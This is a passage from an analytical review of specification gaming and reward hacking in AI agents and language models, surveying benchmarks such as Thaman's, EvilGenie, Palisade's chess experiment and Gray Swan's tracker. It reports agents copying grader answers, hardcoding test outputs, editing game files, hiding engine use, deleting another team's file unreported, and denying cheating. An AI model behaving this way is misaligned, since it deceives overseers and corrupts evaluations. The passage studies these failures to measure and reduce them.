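In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood sugar control for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each of these proxy rewards, then scored the agents' behaviour by a separate true reward.

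In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose twenty cars travel at 55 kilometres an hour if a twenty-first joins them, and at 60 if it doesn't. Stopping the last car raises the average speed from 55 to about 57, but its passengers never arrive.

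As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, while the proxy reward jumped. This sudden new behaviour does not show that a system transformed its problem space, though it may look that way, because Pan and colleagues were comparing separate agents of different sizes. Every agent could slow a car down, and none gained a new action during training.

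Pan and colleagues describe all the factors they varied as "optimization power", which they define as the effective search space of policies open to the agent. That definition merges two of the rival predictors, the size of the space and optimisation pressure. Some of their smaller experiments separate the two better. In Riverraid, they varied only the number of training steps. More training at first improved both rewards, but later raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. The actions and the network stayed the same, so this is evidence for optimisation pressure.

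Pan and colleagues directly tested the effect of a larger action space by rounding a traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, while keeping the network size fixed. If accelerations run from −3 to 3, an ε of 1 allows seven of them, and an ε of 0.1 allows 61, including the original seven. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. One explanation is that the larger set held more policies that scored equally well on the proxy, and nothing in training favored the good ones. Padhi and colleagues' larger grammars similarly increased the number of wrong programs that fitted the examples. The traffic result comes from a single environment, though, and finer actions may also have changed how well the agent learned.

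More capable agents did not always do worse on the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. A few agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

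Whether the larger agents failed in the blood sugar case also depends on whose purpose defines the true reward. The proxy measured the risk to the patient's health, and the true reward measured the cost to a patient who could not easily afford treatment. Larger agents lowered the risk but used more insulin. A patient who cared only about health would have considered their treatment a success. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if fewer than about 4,200 units prevent one visit.

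### Training a model to reason

Experiments on language models can test whether a tendency learned in training leads to gaming. Much of this work concerns reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering and earns reward when the answer passes a check. The checks are mostly for mathematics and code.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the answers, so the model can game the specification by inventing a summary. In another, a sales agent cannot meet its quota with the valid sales in its inbox, but it can record an invalid one. A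 customer service agent can withhold the link to a rating page from angry customers. In two programming settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer.

They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in the OLMo 3 pair, whose first model had already learned from reasoning written by other models. The increase was at least 56 percent in the other three pairs. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 43 percent in the five settings without coding and by 301 percent in the three coding settings.

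These figures mix propensity with capacity. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models without reasoning training had more trouble getting anywhere in complicated settings such as the one with the empty file, and a model that gets stuck early has no chance to game. The rate they measured is a product:

gaming rate = (share of runs that reach the exploit) × (share of those runs that use it).

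Suppose a model reaches the exploit in 25 percent of its runs and uses it in 40 percent of those, for a gaming rate of 10 percent. If training enables it to reach the exploit every time without changing its propensity to use it, the gaming rate rises to 40 percent, a 300 percent increase. The coding figure is especially vulnerable to this problem because one of its three settings is the empty-file setting. The 43 percent rise is probably a better guide to disposition, since some of the other settings require only a choice between answers. The training also contained a lot of code, so models may have learned to exploit faulty tests there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training runs of the frontier models they studied and could not tell how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded.

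*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines a pair of models for which capacity is less of a problem. The tasks have several steps, and each has an honest solution and a possible shortcut. In one, an agent must find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 noticed the grader's index file and copied the answers from it in two commands. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent.

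Of the two DeepSeek models, V3 had the lower rate, at 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero had the highest of all 13 models, at 13.9 percent. The two share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning. They completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8 and 81.2 percent, so a large difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap in their rates.

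Thaman nevertheless warns that this comparison is observational, because the two models differ in all of their later training, not just in reinforcement learning. R1-Zero might have gamed more because of the rewards it received, or because it wasn't trained on the examples that taught V3 how people expect an assistant to behave. Thaman also reports the gap for each of the four families of tasks, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the stated sample. There were ten instances of six steps per family, plus 35 chains of tasks across all families, so even one exploit would be more than 1 percent of a family's runs, yet the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

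In both studies, the members of each pair had the same tools, files and scoring rules, so a larger set of actions cannot explain the differences between them. The remaining explanations are training and the abilities that come with it.

### More effort and longer searches

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much a model reasons before it acts, a test of optimisation pressure. For three of the six models, "low" effort meant 2,480 tokens (word fragments) and "high" effort meant 16,000. The other three had built-in effort levels with those names. All six gamed more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at either effort level.

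More reasoning could plausibly make a model more likely to exploit a loophole, by giving it more chances to find one, or less likely, by giving it more chances to infer that the user would object.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, varied the search around a model instead of the reasoning inside it. Their 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to a whole operating system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The measure of failure is

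gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A program that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 53 percent of the hidden ones therefore has a gap of 45 points.

An outer program decides which version of the code the agent should improve next. Zhao and colleagues tried three strategies for this choice: always continuing from the latest version, keeping the version with the best visible score, and exploring several branches. With Anthropic's Claude Code, all three produced gaps of about 43 to 48 points. With OpenAI's Codex, keeping the best-scoring version produced the largest gap, and with an agent called OpenCode, exploring several branches did. These are changes to T in Wiggins's sense, made by engineers, and they had no consistent effect on the gap.

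Longer searches did not remove the gap between results on the visible and hidden tests. In several settings they made the worst cases worse, which is some evidence that optimisation pressure contributes to the gap. But ordinary mistakes contribute too. An agent that hasn't yet made the parts of a large program work together will fail the hidden tests even if it never tried to game the visible ones. Another agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Both programs are specification failures, but only the second is clear evidence that an agent tailored its work to the tests.

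### When the intended solution is harder

Wiggins's framework predicts that failures cluster where the intended solution is hard to find. Several experiments test this by making the task harder to solve as intended while leaving the exploit available.

Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits, misleading files and extra hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 commands, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including two that had used no exploits on the standard tasks.

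| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the Claude models are too small to be significant by themselves, but 13 models would be very unlikely to move in the same direction by chance.

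*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in games, where difficulty is easier to control. The researchers gave each agent a small file system alongside the game, hid the solution in one of the files, and planted a bug in the game's rules. Software recorded whether the agent opened that file or exploited the bug. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. For most models and games, exploits became more common with each increase in difficulty.

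The researchers then kept the game the same and made the exploit harder. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, they encrypted the file, placed it among many decoys, and put the key in another directory. Agents used the exploit less often when the file was better hidden. The choice between the intended solution and a loophole seems to depend on how much effort each takes, even when the system is capable of both.

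Task length also matters, but its effect is harder to interpret. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven, with each task needing the results of those before it. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Some increase is inevitable because longer chains contain more opportunities for an exploit. If each task had a 1.5 percent chance of one, the chance for the whole chain would rise steadily, from 3 percent for two tasks to 7.3 percent for five and 10 percent for seven, with no jump. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single exploit changed its exploit rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

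Faulty tests can make it much harder, and sometimes practically impossible, for an honest solution to pass. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) identified such tests in nine of 154 programming problems. Either some tests broke the problem's own rules, or the scoring program accepted only one of several correct answers. The table shows how often three coding agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. Each agent also solved one or two of the nine problems honestly.

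| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

These tests rejected correct solutions, whereas most discussions of loose specifications concern scores that accept wrong ones. In the notation introduced for the Lego arm, E(U) left out correct solutions that belonged to D(U). Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but *ImpossibleBench* (2025) deliberately creates a similar conflict, using programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. It reports that GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time on one set of these tasks.

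Letting models give up on a task can reduce this kind of gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told some models to skip any task they could not do. In the setting with the empty file, gaming then fell below 3 percent for every model except xAI's Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. This worked less well in the programming settings, where the model could give up by entering a special command. Because an added option can make gaming less common, the range of a system's options is a poor predictor of gaming unless one also knows whether the added options make honest behaviour easier.

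### Closing loopholes and changing instructions

If loose specifications permit these failures, tightening them should reduce the failures for every kind of system. Thaman tested this by protecting the grader's files, checking answer formats more strictly, verifying each step and removing access to files the task did not require. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, which leaves little room for differences between models. The share of tasks completed hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

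Some of these measures also shrank the system's space. An agent cannot copy answers from a file it can no longer open, however the grader works. Restricting file access alone cut exploits by 36.9 percent, while better protection and stricter checks around the grader cut them by 41.5 percent. The full set of measures therefore tests two predictors at once. Thaman also expects the benefit to diminish as models find subtler exploits.

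Instructions are a weaker safeguard. Roth and colleagues gave agents either the game's rules alone, an order to follow the rules, or an explicit ban on hacking. All five models exploited the games less as the instructions became stricter, but the ban did not eliminate it. Raising the stakes had surprisingly little effect. Models from Anthropic and Google even hacked less when the prompt said their existence depended on winning.

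Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues went further and prohibited the exact exploit in each setting. This brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but reduced it only slightly in the programming settings. They point out that in ordinary work, users would seldom know which exploit to prohibit.

### Chess, cheating and the meaning of "ability"

The best-known dispute about wording concerns a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. The experiment pitted language models against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. Each model could run commands on a computer that held the game's files, and the prompt told it to win and to "take a look around". When losing, some reasoning models edited the file that recorded the position to give themselves a winning one. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of runs, o1-preview in 36 percent, and two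 Claude models in none.

Every model had the same files and commands, so differences in their behaviour reflect their dispositions and possibly their ability to spot the exploit. Critics objected to calling the behaviour cheating, arguing that whether an edit counts as cheating depends on the social setting. A programmer who edits a game file to test whether Stockfish resigns correctly isn't cheating, and neither is a prisoner who edits one to open a door that unlocks when the engine loses. A prompt that invites a model to look around and asks only for a win might reasonably describe a puzzle about a computer instead of a game of chess. David Joerg of Chess.com took a related position in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, calling AI "just extremely literal" and saying people must state their rules exactly.

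The experiment's defenders replied that nearly all chess games follow standard rules, which the models know. They added that most models left the files alone, whereas more would have edited them if that were the natural reading of the task. The critics answered that the rules of chess are the same in every setting, so a model cannot use them to determine whether it is in a game or a puzzle. Others thought blame was irrelevant, since the CoastRunners boat was considered a specification failure without anyone attributing malice to it.

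A specification failure, as defined here, does not require bad intent. If Palisade wanted a game of chess, editing the board was a failure. The critics' objection matters more for what we can infer about the model, since a failure that follows an ambiguous request may reflect the person who wrote the request more than the model.

Researchers can test whether ambiguous instructions lead models to hack by changing the wording of the prompt. In an adapted version of the test, o3 carried out or attempted a hack in 72 percent of runs with the original wording, and in 12 percent when the prompt added "Please don't cheat." For o1-preview, the rate fell from 16 percent to zero. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on the wording, but ambiguity cannot easily explain why o3 still hacked or tried to in 12 percent of runs.

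Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a similar experiment by Dean Valentine on a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hoang told Astra in the prompt that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might fairly count them as part of its ability. When a linked file defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine and lost all five games.

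Hoang then looked for the shortest wording that would have this effect without banning the engine. Hoang tried 41 versions in three games each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each.

| Change to the original prompt | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| "Your ability" becomes "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
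| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The new games were necessary because three games are too few to identify a good wording. If Astra had used the engine half the time under all 41 versions, about five would have produced three clean games by luck. Even ten games leave a lot of uncertainty, since a result of 1 in 10 is compatible with a true rate above 40 percent. But the difference from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

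Astra had the same engine, actions and scoring rule throughout, so this experiment isolates the effect of the specification's wording more cleanly than any of the others. When the prompt included "your own reasoning", Astra played nine games without the engine and lost them, although it could have used it to win. It was evidently not just pursuing the highest score. As Hoang argues, this weakens the claim that Astra had knowingly broken a rule in the first 20 games. Those games still failed to measure what the test's author wanted.

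In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long replied that this is little comfort to users. A researcher can try every phrasing and see which one works, but someone who relies on an AI for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. The search for a better prompt supports Long's point, since it took 123 trial games even though Hoang already knew which exploit to look for. Even then, when the definition mentioned knowledge instead of reasoning, the AI used the engine in three games out of ten.

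### Options the agents added for themselves

Roth and colleagues come closest to an experiment on a changing problem space, because their formal description includes the change. They add a set of file commands, W, to the original game's set of moves, A, so the agent can choose from A ∪ W. Without W, the agent could not open the hidden solution. However, the researchers supplied all these commands before play began, so their results concern a larger space, not a system that enlarges its own.

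One experiment by Roth and colleagues follows agents as they change their approach. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but after opening it once, they nearly always opened it again. The researchers describe hacking as "addictive". By the convention used for the collected cases, this counts as learned behaviour that leaves the system's space unchanged.

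It is also unclear how much the memory contributed. Suppose the agents exploit every game in half of the runs and no games in the other half. Half of all games would then contain an exploit, but every game that followed an exploit in the same run would contain one, even if the agents remembered nothing. To measure the effect of memory, an experimenter would have to erase it after the first exploit in some runs and compare the later games with those in runs where it was kept.

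The same games could also test transformation. One group of agents would have the file commands from the start. The other would start with the ordinary moves and a simple language in which it could write the same commands. Both would have the same number of turns. If transformation itself makes gaming more likely, the second group should open the hidden solution more often. The results on exploit difficulty suggest that it would do so less often, because it would have to spend turns writing the commands.

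## Comparisons across models: reframing ability, capability and gaming rates

If the ability to change a problem space leads to specification gaming, models that are better at reframing problems should game more often. Testing this requires measuring both how well each model reframes problems on tasks with no loophole to exploit and how often it games specifications. Each study below measures only one of these.

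### A mathematics test based on Boden's categories

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark that tests three kinds of generalisation, adapted from Boden. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates, so researchers can train a model on one kind of problem and test it on a related one. Exploratory generalisation means applying a familiar method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided polygon after training on an eight-sided one. Compositional generalisation means combining two methods learned separately. Transformative generalisation means finding a different method when the familiar one fails or becomes very laborious.

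One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. A solver can count the arrangements for each possible number of Cs and add them up. The matching test problem asks for the number of words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The casework gets longer as n grows, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words possible without the limit on copies and subtract those that break it. Only the three words that repeat one letter n times do, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when n is 5.

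Another test problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Training has taught the model to list the possible rational roots and try each one. Here they are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4,

which is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. The new variable makes a short solution possible, much as extra variables allow short proofs about the mutilated chessboard.

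Sun and colleagues tested transformative generalisation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, before and after reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems of the familiar kind. Before training, it usually solved fewer than 20 percent of the transformative problems, and afterwards it often solved none. Its transformative score rose noticeably in only one of the seven settings, by 10 points, and there it still used the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler test problems. On matrix rank problems, the model started with an unusually high transformative score of 70 percent. Training raised its score on familiar matrix problems by 56 points but lowered the transformative score by 30.

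Exploratory generalisation improved much more. On one family of logic puzzles, training on easy examples raised accuracy on harder ones by 53 points. The training evidently made the model better at using a method it had already learned, but no more likely or able to abandon that method.

This result is awkward for the hypothesis because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reasoning training increases gaming. If both effects occurred in one model, its gaming would have risen without any improvement in reframing. But Sun and colleagues trained a small model on narrow sets of problems, while the reasoning training in the other study was far broader, so the two results may not be comparable.

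The benchmark also measures something narrower than the ability to invent a new problem space. The researchers controlled the last stage of the model's training, but not its earlier training data. A model may have already learned the substitution x = t − 2/t, in which case a correct answer shows recall. A model might also find the substitution and still give a wrong answer because of an algebra mistake. An experimenter could separate algebra mistakes from failures to find the substitution by giving the substitution as a hint. If accuracy then rose from 10 to 60 percent, finding the substitution was the main obstacle, whereas a rise to only 15 percent would mean the model was mostly failing at the algebra.

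OMEGA's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Sun and colleagues tested the stronger models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, only on harder versions of familiar problems, where their accuracy fell towards zero. AI systems have since produced much more advanced mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts the conjecture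 among the big open problems in optimization.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the answer was outside their problem space. That doesn't show how the AI reached it. Wiggins's point that a product seldom reveals whether its creator changed the rules also applies to proofs. These results show that low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to current ability, but they don't provide a new score for reframing.

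### Prompting a model to change its assumptions

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, take a more direct approach and instruct a language model to change the rules. They describe a task by a problem P, immutable requirements H and mutable rules or assumptions R. The space of admissible solutions is

S(P, H, R) = {s | s addresses P while satisfying H and R}.

In this notation, transformational search replaces R with another set of rules, R′, and then looks for members of S(P, H, R′). The requirements H stay the same.

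The language model carries out each step itself. It receives P and H, lists the assumptions it considers changeable, and proposes five changes, such as dropping, relaxing or reversing an assumption. It then judges whether each change preserves the goal, preserves the task's core difficulty, and opens up a meaningfully different set of solutions. Only changes that pass all three checks go forward to an ordinary search for solutions.

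Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tried the method with GPT-4o on three design tasks: a traffic policy for a single-lane bridge, an electricity tariff to reduce peak demand, and a programme to strengthen ties between social groups. Each method produced ten solutions per task. Ten PhD students judged the solutions, and the creativity score is the average of novelty and usefulness. The table compares the transformational method with the best of the other GPT-4o methods, and its feasibility with that of a single plain prompt.

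| Task | Creativity, transformational | Creativity, best other method | Feasibility, transformational | Feasibility, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Electricity | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Society | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The students rated the transformational solutions as less feasible on all three tasks. This could be an early sign that changing assumptions produces solutions that break requirements people care about, but with ten solutions per cell the differences are too small to confirm this. The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave them clearly lower feasibility scores only on the social task. Across methods and tasks, its creativity scores correlated fairly well with the students' (0.71), but its feasibility scores hardly correlated with theirs (0.04). Feasibility is the measure closest to specification failure, so an automated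 judge would be a poor way to count failures here.

Changing the rules helped less when the task was more constrained. On 100 tasks that asked for a scientific hypothesis, this time with Qwen3-14B, the exploratory method ranked first of seven and the transformational method ranked sixth.

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani also ran the transformational method without its rule-changing step, leaving everything else unchanged. A judge preferred the full version in 54.2 percent of comparisons, a result chance could easily produce with 100 tasks. This is still the kind of comparison needed to test the hypothesis, because both versions use the same model and the same later search. However, the judge compared the quality of hypotheses, and the tasks had no planted loopholes. Researchers could run both versions on tasks with planted loopholes and count the solutions that exploit one.

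#### Which assumptions are fixed?

To separate H from R, somebody must know what belongs in H. In the bridge task, the aim is to minimise the average delay. H contains the requirements that the designer may not build new infrastructure and that traffic must flow in one direction at a time.

Suppose 90 cars arrive from the north and 10 from the south. A policy that never lets the southern cars cross avoids the time lost switching direction. If the average counts only cars that cross, this policy may get the best score. It satisfies everything in H, because nobody wrote down that drivers from both sides must be able to cross. The model could therefore treat that assumption as part of R and drop it.

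Let H* be H plus the requirements that the designer assumed but did not state. A specification failure is a solution in S(P, H, R′) that scores well but violates H*. The check on whether a change preserves the goal is meant to catch such cases, but the model performs it without access to H*.

The check's protection depends on whether the model can recognise a bad change it has just proposed. Suppose one proposal in five violates H*. If the model approves 90 percent of the good proposals and 30 percent of the bad ones, about 8 percent of the approved changes will be bad. But the gap in understanding that led the model to propose a bad change may also lead it to approve that change. If it approves good and bad proposals equally often, one approved change in five will still be bad, and a search for the highest score may then favour the bad ones.

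A model cannot infer H* from H alone. It can also use what it has learned about how people normally do things, which for most models would include the fact that a bridge should serve both sides. This should work best on ordinary tasks and is less reliable on unusual ones, where there is little established practice to follow and a new framing would be most useful.

Universe of Thoughts states each changed assumption in words, so a designer could review the list before the search begins. For instance, the setter of VanLehn's river puzzle could reject a proposal to let the men swim. The list would also give designers a record of how the system changed its problem space, which they lack with most learning systems. They would still have to foresee what a harmless-looking change would permit.

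### Gaming rates in December 2026

The most recent broad comparison of gaming rates is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety benchmarks from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

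| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
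| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, so the difference between Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to come from a single scenario, because a model has to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 to reach 62.8 percent.

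### Capability as a predictor

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Astra had roughly tied it. These two models have the highest capability scores and are also among the models that cheated least. Their scores are nearly equal, so the difference in scores does not explain why their gaming rates differ by a factor of five.

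If greater capability by itself made gaming more common, these two models should be near the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking. They can presumably carry out most of the exploits that Gemini 3.8 Flash uses, so something other than ability must usually prevent this. Their developers may have trained them more effectively against cheating. Newer models also often cheat less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and both of the Gemini 4 models in the table cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

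Other tests give some support to the idea that a developer's training matters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest gaming rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models, and two Claude models also did well in Thaman's benchmark. These tests used earlier models and different tasks, yet Grok and Claude ranked at similar ends. OpenAI's position has changed more. Its o3 model was among the worst in Thaman's benchmark and in the Palisade chess experiment, but its newest models lead Gray Swan's table.

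The strongest models may also have less need to cheat. In the experiments that varied difficulty, agents used exploits more often when the honest solution was harder, and the same task is easier for Astra than for a weaker model. On a fixed set of scenarios, a low cheating rate could therefore reflect either a preference for honest work or the ability to do it. Gray Swan could separate the two by giving each model tasks matched to its ability, such as ones it can solve honestly about half the time. If Astra still rarely cheated on those, its low rate would reflect a preference for honest work.

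Capability and gaming can also be negatively correlated across models even when greater capability increases gaming. Suppose one developer trains hard against gaming, and its models have capability scores of 165 and 175 and game in 2 and 4 percent of runs. Another developer does little about gaming, and its models score 145 and 155 and game in 40 and 45 percent of runs. Gaming rises with capability within each developer's models, but the two most capable of the four models game least.

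There is some evidence of this kind of interaction. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to game tasks where the harm was minor, then tested them on tasks where it was serious. Successful gaming of the serious tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent. The gaming generalised further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so capability may amplify a disposition that training has already created. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the gaming carry over.

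*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that more capable models game their specifications in more sophisticated ways. Subtler exploits are harder to detect. If an evaluator catches nine in ten exploits from a weak model but only one in ten from a strong one, the strong model could appear to game its specifications far less often even if both do so equally often.

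#### When gaming counts as capability

Gaming can also distort capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent after the auditors removed the passes that involved cheating. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold.

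Counting cheated passes as successes creates a false correlation between capability and gaming. Suppose two models can each solve 25 percent of the tasks honestly, and one of them passes another 20 percent by cheating. A benchmark that counts only passes would score them at 25 and 45 percent, so the model that games more would look nearly twice as capable. Comparing capability with gaming rates requires a capability score that either comes from tests that are hard to game or excludes cheated passes.

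The problem is likely to grow. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators have to think more about loopholes in their tasks as models get better at solving problems, particularly since models may have learned to exploit them in training.

### How stable a gaming rate is

Comparing models by their gaming rates makes sense only if a model's rate on one test indicates how it would behave elsewhere. Results from cybersecurity tests suggest caution. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In the audit Kouremetis describes, all but one of the 22 models cheated, and cheating continued at a lower rate under strict instructions not to cheat.

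The finding that every model cheated can't be used to rank them. A model that games in 1 percent of its runs has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300 runs, so even a model with a very low rate would probably game at least once if the institute ran it often enough. The finding does show that all five models were capable of gaming. The models' denials also mean that evaluators can't measure gaming by asking the models about it afterwards.

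Rates from different audits are also hard to compare. Kouremetis cites an earlier government audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. In the new audit, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. Some of that difference comes from the denominator, since cheated passes made up only about 15 percent of all attempts in the new audit (41.5 − 26.1 = 15.4). That is still about fifty times the earlier figure, but the two audits also differed in their models and in how they looked for cheating.

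A slight change of setting can move a model's gaming rate from one end of the scale to the other. In Hoang's chess experiment, a few words in the prompt largely determined whether GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine. GPT-6 Astra is a predecessor of the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table.

#### Seeing another agent cheat

Gaming rates depend on teammates' behavior as well as on wording. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Teammates shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

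An agent that sees a cheat learns that it is possible and how to do it, so this jump could reflect a gain in capacity as well as propensity. Another of Vaid's experiments helps to separate the two by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most still copied one labelled as rejected. Both groups had seen the same exploit, so the label must have affected their willingness to use it. But the effect was small, which suggests that much of the jump came from learning about the exploit.

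The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. The agents that had seen a cheat had no solution to the new problem to copy, so they had picked up either a general kind of exploit or a general willingness to cheat.

These results suggest that reframing ability could matter in groups of agents in a way that tests of single agents would miss. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of discovering an unusual exploit, a group of 20 has a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The others can then copy it without reframing anything themselves. The number of failures in the group would depend on its most inventive member and on how readily the rest imitate it, and the average reframing score might predict very little.

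#### Recognising a test

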